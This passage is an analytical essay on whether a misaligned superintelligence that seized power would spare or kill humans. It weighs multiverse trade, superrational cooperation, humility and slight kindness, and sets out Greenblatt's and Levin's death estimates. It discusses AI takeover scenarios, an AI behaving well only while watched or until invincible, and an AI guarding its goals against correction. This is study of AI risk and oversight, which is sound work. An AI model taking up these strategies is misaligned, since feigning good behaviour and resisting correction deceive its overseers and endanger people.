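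The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so if the AI valued matter by weight, the survivors would have to offer much less for a planet than for a star, and they could still trade for one planet at those odds. But after about 18 more accidents, they could not offer enough even for that, and Soares guessed that the real odds were much worse for people who were already watching an AI take over.

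Matolcsi objects that the winners don't have to come from branches that split off today. They could be a civilization that took a different course 200 years ago, as long as it was similar enough to ours to think of the same plan. Soares replies that people in a branch that split off recently would care most about saving us, but hardly any of them would survive, while those in more distant branches would survive more often but have many more lost civilizations to save and less reason to choose ours.

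Matolcsi also questioned how Soares could believe in such tiny odds and still work on AI safety. Quantum accidents probably decided whether Soares or some less able sibling was born. If all the accidents of the past fifty years could barely change humanity's chances, the birth of one researcher could not have changed them much, and Soares might do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares answered that he acts for the sake of worlds where his choices still matter. He agreed that 75 accidents starting fifty years ago would very probably be enough to save humanity, but guessed that 75 starting today would not.

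Soares therefore doesn't show that success is too rare across all civilizations like ours. But if delay matters to the AI, the winners can be unable to compensate it even when success is not astronomically rare. Matolcsi concedes that at odds of one in a billion, compensating the AI for a year's delay would be difficult. By the same arithmetic, it would take ten times everything the winners owned.

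While working out the terms of a bet, Matolcsi persuaded Soares to give up one of his objections, that the winners could not tell which doomed civilizations had really existed and would waste their payments on imaginary ones. The winners could, for example, wait until real aliens were about to launch a misaligned AI and then test that AI. Soares still thinks the scheme comes down to a simpler one, in which aliens buy copies of people from the AI that defeated them. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to record people's brains, but it could kill the people afterwards, and the aliens might do something very strange with the copies.

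Even an AI that accepted the deal might kill many people while taking over. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the deaths, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI that might otherwise lose the race for the whole universe. He offers the argument as a strong reason to doubt that an AI takeover has more than an 80% chance of killing everyone. He also says it would be a very bad idea to rely on it.

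### The choices of similar agents

A may also be able to infer from its own decision how other agents will decide. Suppose the two players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are exact copies in identical rooms. They will make the same choice, so each will get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that each should therefore cooperate, even though neither can influence the other and defecting still looks better whatever the other does. He called this way of thinking superrationality.

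Hofstadter denied that the argument involved any strange kind of influence. Children who divide 507 by 13 all get the same answer because they are doing the same calculation, and rational players who work out what it is rational to do will likewise all reach the same conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists consider only what an action brings about, so they recommend defecting even against a copy. Evidential decision theorists also consider what the action would be evidence for, and they recommend cooperating.

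Exact copies are rare, and the argument weakens as the players become less alike. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers two players who can each keep a small benefit or give the other a larger one. If they always choose alike, giving is worthwhile whenever the benefit given is larger than the one kept. If each is 80% likely to match the other's choice, the benefit given must be at least 5/3 times as large, because giving raises the chance of receiving by only 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%. It must be 5 times as large if the likelihood is 60%, and 50 times as large if it is 51%.

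Oesterheld thinks the argument matters most for agents too far apart ever to meet. If the universe is vast enough, it probably contains many beings who think about such problems much as we do. One agent's cooperation might make each of a billion others only 1% more likely to cooperate, but that would still mean 10 million more cooperators on average. He also argues that an agent should help those who can never repay it, because this is evidence that others will help the agent where it can't repay them.

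One of Oesterheld's examples is almost exactly the case of A and B. A civilization meets a primitive neighbour with very weak defences, and advisers urge the stronger civilization's leader to destroy the neighbour and take its resources. Most civilizations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to ignore this advice if civilizations make decisions in similar enough ways. Unlike the norms that Critch describes, this reason does not depend on what anyone would call good.

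Suppose that destroying B is worth 3 to A, but A sees a 1% chance that a stronger civilization will find A and could inflict a loss of 1,000. If A's restraint is evidence that the stronger civilization is 60 percentage points more likely to show restraint too, sparing B is worth 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 6, so A refrains. If the increase is only 10 points, sparing B is worth 1, so A strikes.

### The agent at the top

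Now suppose A learns that it is the strongest civilization anywhere. Its chance of meeting a stronger one falls to zero, and so does the value of restraint. Oesterheld shows how such knowledge can stop a whole group from cooperating. He imagines a long line of similar people, each of whom can help only those further down. If they don't know their places, each has a reason to help, because choosing to help suggests that those above are helping too. If they do know, the first person sees that nobody is above to help them and keeps everything. The second can predict this and does the same, and so on down the line. He suggests that civilizations might hide partly to avoid this result.

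A might still refrain if it kept to a policy that it would have chosen before learning its position. Oesterheld illustrates this with a perfectly reliable predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100. An agent that pays anyway is called updateless, and an updateless A might spare B even after learning that nobody could ever threaten it. But on many accounts of rational choice, A should use what it has learned, and nobody knows which kind of agent a superintelligence would be.

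The argument would be weaker, too, if humans and a superintelligence reasoned so differently that neither's choice gave much evidence about the other's. The AI might also be able to predict humans directly. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who has watched many earlier games, and can now predict players' replies almost perfectly, tells you that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you lose the usual reason to cooperate.

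That may not matter much if humans can't hurt the AI. The AI would be more interested in what its choice suggested about other superintelligences, whose reasoning might be much closer to its own. But they could all follow a rule that protected superintelligences and left humans out. Oesterheld says that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who does not cooperate in this way at all, and most humans may belong in that group. He warns against narrower rules, because an agent that looks for convenient exceptions has reason to fear that stronger agents are looking for them too. An AI that protected only agents at least as powerful as itself might therefore worry that a stronger agent's rule excluded it.

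### Waiting to be sure

A could also be mistaken about what it wants. If it spares B, it can usually still strike later, but it can't undo B's destruction if it later comes to value B. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that A will come to value B, multiplied by how much A would then gain from having spared it, is greater than what A would lose by waiting.

A can lose much less by waiting than by sparing B for good. Suppose striking is worth 3 to A and a year's delay reduces that by 1%, or 0.03. Suppose also that, if A came to value B, it would be 100 better off for having waited. A should then wait if it sees more than a 0.03% chance of changing its mind within the year. If A gave up the strike forever, it would lose the full 3, so the chance would have to be above 3%.

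These figures assume that B stays weak. If B might build something dangerous during the year, A loses more by waiting and could miss its chance to strike for free. Waiting also makes sense only if A learns something from it. If A thinks about the question for a century and becomes almost certain that it will never value B, even a loss of 0.03 a year will be too much, and it will strike. So doubt of this kind may only postpone the strike.

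A might also be able to keep its options open with fewer resources than sparing B would take. Nelson noted that an AI which had destroyed the world might change its mind and create a new one for people to live in. If A could record B in enough detail to restore it later, it could take B's land now and keep the recording. B might care a great deal whether the restored beings were the same ones, but A might not.

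*Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) recommends building this kind of doubt into AI. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, thinks superintelligence might well cause human extinction but, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, does not think this is almost certain. He suggests making AIs humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI would take seriously the chance that it was wrong, even when arguing with people who knew far less. He compares it to a professor who can easily out-argue a student about Kant but still admits that the student may be right. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert colleague who disagrees, and an AI could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

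A cautious AI would take a small step, wait to see how others reacted and then think again. It would often refrain from doing what it thought best if this would be disruptive. Schwitzgebel worries about the usual rule that an agent should bring about whichever outcome it calculates to be better. If one agent can bring about an outcome alone, it may do so even if 99% of the others think the outcome is worse. Suppose that 100 agents could each destroy B, that destroying B would be a mistake, and that each has a 1% chance of thinking otherwise. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

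A multilateral AI would therefore seek the approval of others, including humans and AIs with different goals, without manipulating them into agreeing. Schwitzgebel cites Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. He adds that a superintelligence might be unable to predict what another one will do without working through all of the other's reasoning, so even a very capable AI would have good reason to move slowly.

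He also suggests that an AI influenced by Daoism might value humans as a nature lover values wild animals, and let them live their own lives. One commenter worried that such an AI might put preserving natural beauty ahead of what people wanted, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The commenter later called the idea dangerous, because the AI might feel free to manage or experiment on us. This version also relies on more than doubt, since an AI that valued human life this way would already have a reason to spare people for their own sake.

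Schwitzgebel thinks people could design a humble AI, but he does not predict that every superintelligence would be humble. Greater intelligence might make an AI doubt its beliefs without making it doubt its goals. The professor can be wrong about Kant because Kant meant something in particular, but an AI that wants paperclips may see nothing comparable to be wrong about in its goal. It might accept that it could be mistaken about how to make the most paperclips, which would give it a reason to study humans before destroying them, but only until it had learned whatever was useful.

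An AI that is certain of its goals sees no chance of discovering that it values humans, so even the smallest loss from waiting is too much. It might still expect its goals to change, for instance because of an error in its code, but it would want to prevent that. If its goal is to make paperclips, a future version that cared about humans would make fewer of them. The possibility of coming to value humans gives an agent a reason to keep its rival alive only if the agent would regard its new values as a correction.

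## The case that a little kindness is enough

An AI that already cared about humans would not need such doubts to spare them. Even a little care might be enough if Christiano is right that sparing humans would take only a billionth to a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Nearly all of that loss would come from delay. To keep the Earth livable, the AI would have to expand its industry a little more slowly at first, which Christiano guesses would set it back by something closer to a month than a year. Leaving the energy in forests and people unused would add almost nothing to the loss, and the sunlight that falls on Earth matters even less to an AI with many stars. For comparison, a trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is worth about $100. Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

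### What counts as kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring whether weaker agents that already exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get it, so an agent with a kindness of one millionth would spend a millionth of its resources. He is interested only in very small amounts, enough for a trivial effort to help a weaker species but not for a large sacrifice.

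An AI could be kind in this sense without sharing human values in general. It might have no interest in music or friendship and fill other galaxies with things people would find pointless. But kindness requires more than liking to have a species around. Someone who only enjoyed the sight of cows could replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects, while a kind person would try to work out what the cows wanted.

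People kill cows, and they spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano claims that people kill cows when it meaningfully helps them get something else, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. The comparison is alarming if an AI would have as much use for human bodies or land as people have for beef. It is more hopeful if humans are merely in the way and removing them would add only a billionth to the AI's resources.

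### Whether an AI would have any

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano estimates that they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker agents. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way, and he thinks neither has justified such confidence.

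Christiano expects most minds to have many untidy preferences instead of one simple goal. The more preferences a mind has, and the less they depend on one another, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of their total weight will be on something kind. Training would hardly select against such a small amount. It might favour kindness, since developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward them for being helpful. Humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone aiming for it, so he doesn't think a failure to align an AI would show that it had no kindness at all.

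Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that helped to make humans kind, such as needing to trade favours and understanding others partly through empathy. He takes the list as a reason to think that very different minds would not be kind. Christiano thinks a long list suggests the opposite. If kindness had a single cause, humans might be a fluke. But if it had ten independent causes, each with an even chance of occurring in another kind of mind, only about one mind in a thousand would have none of them. This argument seems stronger for aliens than for AIs, because a machine that never had relatives or neighbours might lack most of the ten causes at once, although it might have others that humans lack.

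One counterargument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped human feelings while people were still fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness often made the AI do worse in training, it would eventually stop being kind. Christiano doubts that kindness would be much of a disadvantage, but nobody knows how much kindness a superintelligence would keep, because values learned in training do not always carry over to new situations.

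Competition could also eliminate kindness after training. If AIs design their own successors and the greediest ones multiply fastest, a small concern for humans might disappear over many generations. One reply is that an AI with a slight concern for humans could still do whatever it needed to stay in power, then be kind once it was secure. That seems right unless the competition is so fierce that an AI couldn't save humans and still keep its place.

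Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, doubted that an AI would stay kind to existing beings after enough thought. It might conclude that the creatures who happen to be alive have no stronger claim to its kindness than those it could make instead. He compared this with people who used to care about gods in the sky. Their descendants stopped because they had come to see the world in terms that left no place for such gods, not because they had become crueller. Habryka thinks he might himself end up giving no special weight to beings who were alive in 2022.

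Christiano replied that this amounted to a prediction about what humans would want after long reflection, and that most people would find it hard to believe. He doesn't expect humanity to abandon 99% of its kindness to existing beings if it has time to think. His reply is persuasive about people, but less reassuring about an AI that began with much less kindness and different ideas about what a person is.

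### Slight caring and small shares

An agent can care about something without ever devoting resources to it. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys peaches every time, not 99% of the time. An AI might similarly prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still give up the humans for a little more of something it liked better.

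This is a serious objection because a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources can be enormous in absolute terms. Ord calculates that a year's delay loses about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore loses a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars if the galaxy has 100 billion. An AI that valued every star equally and thought humanity was worth a million stars would let people die rather than accept that delay. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations per second. All of today's computers would need roughly three billion years to match one second of that work.

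Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, answered that the shopper has only a slight preference. He meant an agent that would spend a billionth of its resources on humans even after learning how much it had. He thinks people often care this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, since humans merely happened to be using the matter first.

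So even if sparing humans takes only a small proportion of the AI's resources, the AI must also judge the loss by that proportion, or follow something like a rule against killing people for small gains. Greenblatt considers this fairly natural, while his critics think it is a human quirk that comes from failing to feel the difference between large numbers, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share it.

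### Greenblatt's estimate

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of living people would die, averaged over many possible outcomes that range from almost no deaths to everyone dying. He puts the probability of extinction at about 25%. Christiano similarly estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions.

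Greenblatt counts some things as death even though they leave a person alive in a sense. One is altering people without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying. Another is uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, if they would object to it even on reflection.

He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Effect on people | Chance of extinction |
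|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% die on average, if growth does not cause extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes combined, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to about half.

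A small concern for humans would matter most for preventing deaths from industrial growth. Without any reason to keep people alive, the AI might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart. Greenblatt thinks it could avoid killing them while giving up little, by growing at full speed until it could build shelters, then pausing while it moved people in. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth undamaged would probably take longer, perhaps up to a year, but the AI would still give up less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people only as uploads might require giving up about a trillionth. A very slightly kind AI might therefore choose the shelters or the uploads and wreck everything outside.

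He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as a distant civilization, would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough, which leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He also thinks it 30% likely that the AI would care enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. That would overcome many of the obstacles, so he reduces the 20% to about 15%.

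One obstacle is impatience. An AI that values distant galaxies as much as nearby ones loses very little from a month's delay, but one that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about one part in 1,200 by putting everything off for a month. That is about 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept a deal.

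Christiano worries about contests between AIs, which could have the same effect. If the AIs could not agree to slow down, one that stopped to build shelters might lose a large part of its share to the others.

The AI might also make a mistake. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take little effort. A superintelligence could care slightly about humans and never get round to saving them, though Greenblatt thinks this unlikely.

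Small amounts of kindness do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 99% to 99.1%. To an AI that wants the whole universe, that increase is worth a thousandth of everything it hopes to get, which is a million times more than the one billionth it would give up out of kindness. Greenblatt doesn't expect most takeovers to be that deadly, partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Several commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. He replied that avoiding bloodshed also makes others less likely to resist a coup, and that the same could be true for an AI takeover.

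None of this would matter to an AI certain to win. Killing people could not raise its chance of success, so a tiny kindness would only have to outweigh the tiny loss from delay. The kindness argument is therefore strongest for A and B, and weaker for an AI only just strong enough to take over.

In later replies beneath the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt became somewhat less hopeful, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them, to perhaps 35%. He also separated kindness from trade. He thought it about 35% likely that an AI would care enough on its own to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to spend that much at 75%, assuming that it cared about this kind of trade and that nobody was offering more for something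 else. If kindness were the only reason, and it was not enough 20% of the time, it would protect people from industrial growth in only about 28% of cases.

### Levin's higher figure

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin responds to Greenblatt with a much higher estimate, expecting about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. For superintelligence in general, he gives a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if takeovers account for the first two outcomes and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89.

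Levin thinks that people who saw the oceans were about to boil away would fight desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Industrial growth could kill billions by accident while sparing the rest only if the AI cared enough to disarm humanity without killing anyone, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. He considers this combination unlikely.

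He also expects human defences to hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers.

These comparisons explain why the result might be close to all or nothing, but not why the average should be 89%. If it were equally likely that everyone or no one dies, the average would be 50%. Levin seems to get his higher figure by assuming that hardly any takeovers are nearly bloodless. If takeovers also made up 10 points of his 63%, the average would fall to about 70%. Resistance does make bloodless takeovers less likely, as he argues, but mainly when humans could still hurt the AI. An AI that could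 not lose would have less reason to respond to resistance by exterminating people.

Levin's remaining reason is that a rogue AI might not be very rational. When present systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. He imagines a superintelligence that runs a physics experiment, gets a result that overturns its view of the world, and decides to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Such an AI would not calculate how many galaxies it could save or lose. This weakens the kindness argument, which assumes that an AI with a small preference will act on it consistently.

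All these percentages are personal judgements, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate how often misaligned superintelligences care about their makers. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader put the chance that an AI would have even a small reason to keep people alive at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that such a reason would come from preferences it got in training at only about 1%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% cuts the chance that a small reason exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%. Greenblatt and Levin agree that the difference between their estimates shouldn't change what most people do about AI.

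### Caring about the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection, which would apply even if an AI cared about humans. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they distinguish an AI that has all of human values at a low weight from one that has only some of those values. The first might give people a small but pleasant corner of the universe, while the second might do something terrible with them. As an extreme case, they imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might find the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever.

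They don't expect anyone to build that AI, since engineers who could get so close could probably succeed completely. They also doubt that an AI would come to care a little about everything it read about, which they suspect is a human habit connected with peer pressure and tribal life. But they suppose, for the sake of argument, that it did, and that one of its millions of preferences was for "free people getting what they want", to which it would devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe.

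An AI could interpret that preference in many ways. It might grant any wish within a fixed budget of energy, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might keep people apart for their own safety and let most of them ruin their minds with foolish wishes. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might upload everyone and leave them alone, and the first person to master the simulated world might become its permanent dictator.

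Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, to show that there are many kinds of caring and that few would lead to a wonderful future. They are probably right, but a future can be far from wonderful without being as bad as death. People might hate living by the values of the 2020s forever, but most would presumably prefer it to extinction. The list is stronger evidence against humans flourishing than against their surviving.

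Christiano thinks kindness is easier than it has been made to sound. Ordinary people who are trying to help some creatures will try something else if the creatures strongly object. They don't need a complete theory of what the creatures would want after infinite reflection. Soares worries less about help that people would refuse than about a series of changes that they would accept one by one but that would lead somewhere they would never have chosen. But a slightly kind AI could always do less. As one commenter pointed out, anyone afraid of ruining an alien civilization by helping it can leave it alone.

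### People preserved but altered

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

Suppose an AI likes having humans around but would like them better if they never argued, and suppose people do not want to change. All the numbers here are in billionths of the AI's resources. Keeping humans alive takes 1, and the AI values their existence at 5. It values making them stop arguing at another 3, and respecting their refusal to change at either 2 or 4.

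| What the AI does | Net value if respecting their refusal is worth 2 | Net value if respecting their refusal is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys humans | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps them and makes them placid | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 |
| Keeps them as they are | 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 |

Humans survive whether or not the AI alters them, as Christiano would expect, because even a small concern for them is enough for the AI to spend the few resources needed to keep them alive. But it spends those resources either way, so the fact that they are few does not protect humans from being altered. Whether the AI alters them depends on whether it cares more about what they want than about what it would like them to be. Both preferences may be tiny, and the argument that keeping humans alive takes few resources doesn't show which would be larger.

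By Christiano's definition, only the respect for their refusal is kindness. The 5 is more like a liking for cow-shaped objects. He has to argue that an AI that cared about humans at all would probably care about their wishes. He again uses human behavior as evidence, and that evidence is mixed. People have bred dogs to be obedient and would happily make them less messy, but most would not remake their friends to suit themselves, even if they could. Soares guesses that people who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply give it what it wanted.

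Humans can tell an AI what they want, which cows and mosquitoes cannot do. Christiano is writing about weaker creatures that can communicate clearly and whose preferences are about as coherent as those of humans. An AI could more easily understand a refusal from such creatures, but even if it understood perfectly, it might give the refusal little weight.

An AI that wanted placid people might be able to compromise by creating some and leaving the existing people alone, using perhaps another billionth of its resources. This would work if it only wanted placid people to exist, but not if it disliked the existence of quarrelsome ones, just as someone who hates parasites would not be satisfied by a second forest without them. Soares considered a similar compromise, in which people make two copies of an alien civilization and treat them differently, but he doubted that people would bother.

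Greenblatt's definition of death covers the worst alterations, so they are already included in his 8% chance of many deaths. He keeps that figure low because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably not retain such specific wishes about the people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put it much higher, if they granted that the AI cared about people at all. Soares did move towards Christiano on survival. He said the debate had made him take more seriously the possibility, which he put at one in a thousand or more, that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them.

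### The risk of a takeover

Christiano's argument is about what an AI would do after taking over, and he has become very worried that an AI will take over. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that "most people could die" if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligence. One reason for his worry was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done.

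By November Christiano's language was stronger. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview about the coming year, he said the risk of a takeover was more like 10% than 1%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which he called the risk over three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the same audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

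These warnings are consistent with his argument about kindness. He never claimed that a slightly kind AI would avoid killing people when it had much to gain, as an AI fighting for control might. He said in Toronto that many people were reasonably likely to die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if everyone survived, he said, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination.

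## What sparing or destroying a rival shows about an agent's values

People deciding whether to trust a powerful agent want to know its values before it has a chance to take over. The obvious evidence is how it treats weaker parties that it could already destroy, but this is easy to misread because an agent can show restraint out of fear as well as fondness.

### Inferences from a strike

If A destroys B when the direct cost is zero, A expected to do better without B, judged by A's own values. This puts an upper limit on how much A cared about B. In the earlier example, where A stood to gain 3 from B's resources and its own greater safety, a strike would show that A valued B's survival at less than 3. The value could have been 2.9, zero, or −50. A may therefore have cared about B and destroyed it anyway, just as a government that floods a valley to make a reservoir may be sorry about the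 village there.

A's strike doesn't show that A was hostile. A hostile agent would strike if it had nothing to lose, but an agent that isn't hostile might also strike for other reasons, just as nurses and patients are in a hospital for different reasons.

Suppose an observer thinks A is 50% likely to be kind, 49% likely to be indifferent and 1% likely to be hostile, and expects these types to strike 1%, 95% and 100% of the time, respectively. After A strikes, the observer should put kindness at about 1%, indifference at about 97% and hostility at about 2%. The strike is strong evidence against kindness but barely helps distinguish indifference from hostility, because both types would almost always strike. It would be better evidence of hostility if A gave up something of its own to destroy a rival it had no other reason to harm.

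A's strike shows even less about B. If A struck because it thought B was dangerous, we learn only what A believed, and A may have been wrong. If A struck to take B's land, it may never have considered what B valued.

### Inferences from restraint

An agent might spare a rival because it values the rival's survival, believes that striking would go badly, or follows a norm against striking. These reasons lead to different behaviour later. An agent that values the rival will go on sparing it when nobody is watching, while one that fears punishment will stop sparing it once it no longer risks punishment. An agent that follows a norm may stop if it decides that the norm doesn't cover the rival.

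How much an observer learns from restraint depends on how likely other types of agent would be to show it too. Suppose A is equally likely to be kind or indifferent, and a kind agent spares B 99% of the time and destroys it by mistake the other 1%. Let *x* be the chance that an indifferent agent would spare B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is kind, given that it spared B, is 0.99/(0.99 + *x*).

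| Situation | Chance that an indifferent agent spares B | Chance that A is kind, given restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A thinks nobody is watching | 5% | 95% |
| The observer thinks it equally likely that A did or did not fear being watched | 50% | 66% |
| A fears being watched | 95% | 51% |
| A is too weak to win | 99% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the observer learns nothing about the agent's values, because an agent that refrains while it is too weak to win may be friendly or may be waiting until it is strong enough to win.

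Repeated acts of restraint add little evidence of kindness when A fears being watched. Each time A spares B while unwatched, the odds that it is kind rise by a factor of 19.8, but they rise by a factor of only 1.04 when it fears being watched. An observer would need to see about 72 acts of the second kind to learn as much as from a single unwatched one. This assumes that A makes a fresh decision every time. If an indifferent A has adopted a policy of behaving well until the watching stops, later acts of restraint add no evidence beyond the first.

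The starting odds matter too. An observer who initially gave A a 1% chance of being kind, which is closer to how Soares and Yudkowsky think about AI, would raise this to about 17% after one unwatched act of restraint. Christiano might become almost certain after seeing the same act, and neither would be reasoning badly.

An agent's choice to spare or destroy a rival shows the most about its values when the agent believes nobody would know. Such a choice is hard to observe, because someone has to watch the agent without its suspecting this. People who test AI models have the same problem, since a capable model may guess that it is being tested.

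### Gestures that reassure

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined how states can convince one another that they mean well. He found that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly gestures if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture that an untrustworthy player would also have made does not show that a player is trustworthy.

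For example, suppose a state is considering withdrawing some troops from a border. It thinks there is an even chance that its rival will take advantage and the state will lose *x*. If the rival responds well, a trustworthy state gains 10 from the cooperation that follows, but an untrustworthy one gains only 4 because it cares less about cooperating. The trustworthy state will therefore withdraw the troops if *x* is below 10, and the untrustworthy one only if *x* is below 4.

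A withdrawal that risks a loss of 7 is evidence of good intentions, because only an agent with good intentions would make it. A withdrawal that risks a loss of 2 is no evidence, because either type would make it. One that risks a loss of 12 would be very convincing, but neither type would make it.

Now suppose the untrustworthy state could gain 15 by getting its rival to drop its guard. It would then make any gesture that a trustworthy state would make, so no withdrawal could reassure anyone. An AI that obeyed the law only until it became invincible would be in the same position, however much its makers asked it to give up in the meantime.

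B can learn about A's values from A's restraint only if an indifferent A would have wanted to strike. If B owns valuable land that A could take without loss, A gives up the land by sparing B, and B can draw some comfort from that. If B has nothing A could use and poses no threat, an indifferent A would have no reason to strike, so a poorer and weaker B learns less from having survived.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who tried to convince Western governments that his country had changed. In 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men without waiting for NATO to do the same. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would probably not have done that.

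Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted (*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, 2020). This is some evidence against the view that states must always assume the worst about one another, although students playing for small sums have much less to fear from a wrong guess than states do.

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a related problem for a state that always answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. This policy encourages good behaviour now but can make it harder to build trust in the long run. A rival that knows it will be punished for any misstep has reason to behave well whatever its values are, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of those values. The same is true of a closely supervised AI. Tighter supervision may make it safer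 in the short term while making its conduct a less reliable guide to how it would behave unsupervised.

### When each side fears the other

Two agents that both prefer peace can still attack each other if each doubts the other's intentions. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could multiply until they caused a war that neither side wanted. His example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and either may shoot first to avoid being shot.

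Schelling (1980), in the version of the argument in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives two players, R and C, these payoffs:

| | C attacks | C waits |
|---|---|---|
| R attacks | 0 each | R 0.5, C −0.5 |
| R waits | R −0.5, C 0.5 | 1 each |

Each player prefers peace to a successful surprise attack and knows that the other does too. But the other player will still attack with a known probability *P*, because of an accident, a fit of madness or preferences that differ from those in the table. Ignoring the chance of an accident on R's own side, R gets (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* on average by waiting and 0.5(1 − *P*) by attacking. Waiting is better if *P* is below 50%.

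Schelling found that the fears do not multiply when both players calculate like this. If *P* is 49% for both, neither chooses to attack, and each knows that the other has no reason to strike first. If *P* is 51% for one of them, the other will attack in self-defence. The first can foresee this and will attack too. The danger jumps straight from the original risk of an accident to certainty.

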